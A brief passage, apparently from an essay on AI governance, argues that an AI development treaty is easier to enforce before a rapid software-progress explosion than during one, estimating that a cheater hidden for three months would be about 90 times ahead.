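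Such a treaty would be much easier to enforce before an explosion than during one. A country that broke it unnoticed for three months would gain a three-month lead. At today's rate of software progress, the others could make up the difference with more chips. With two-week doublings, the cheater would be about 90 times ahead by the time the others discovered the violation.
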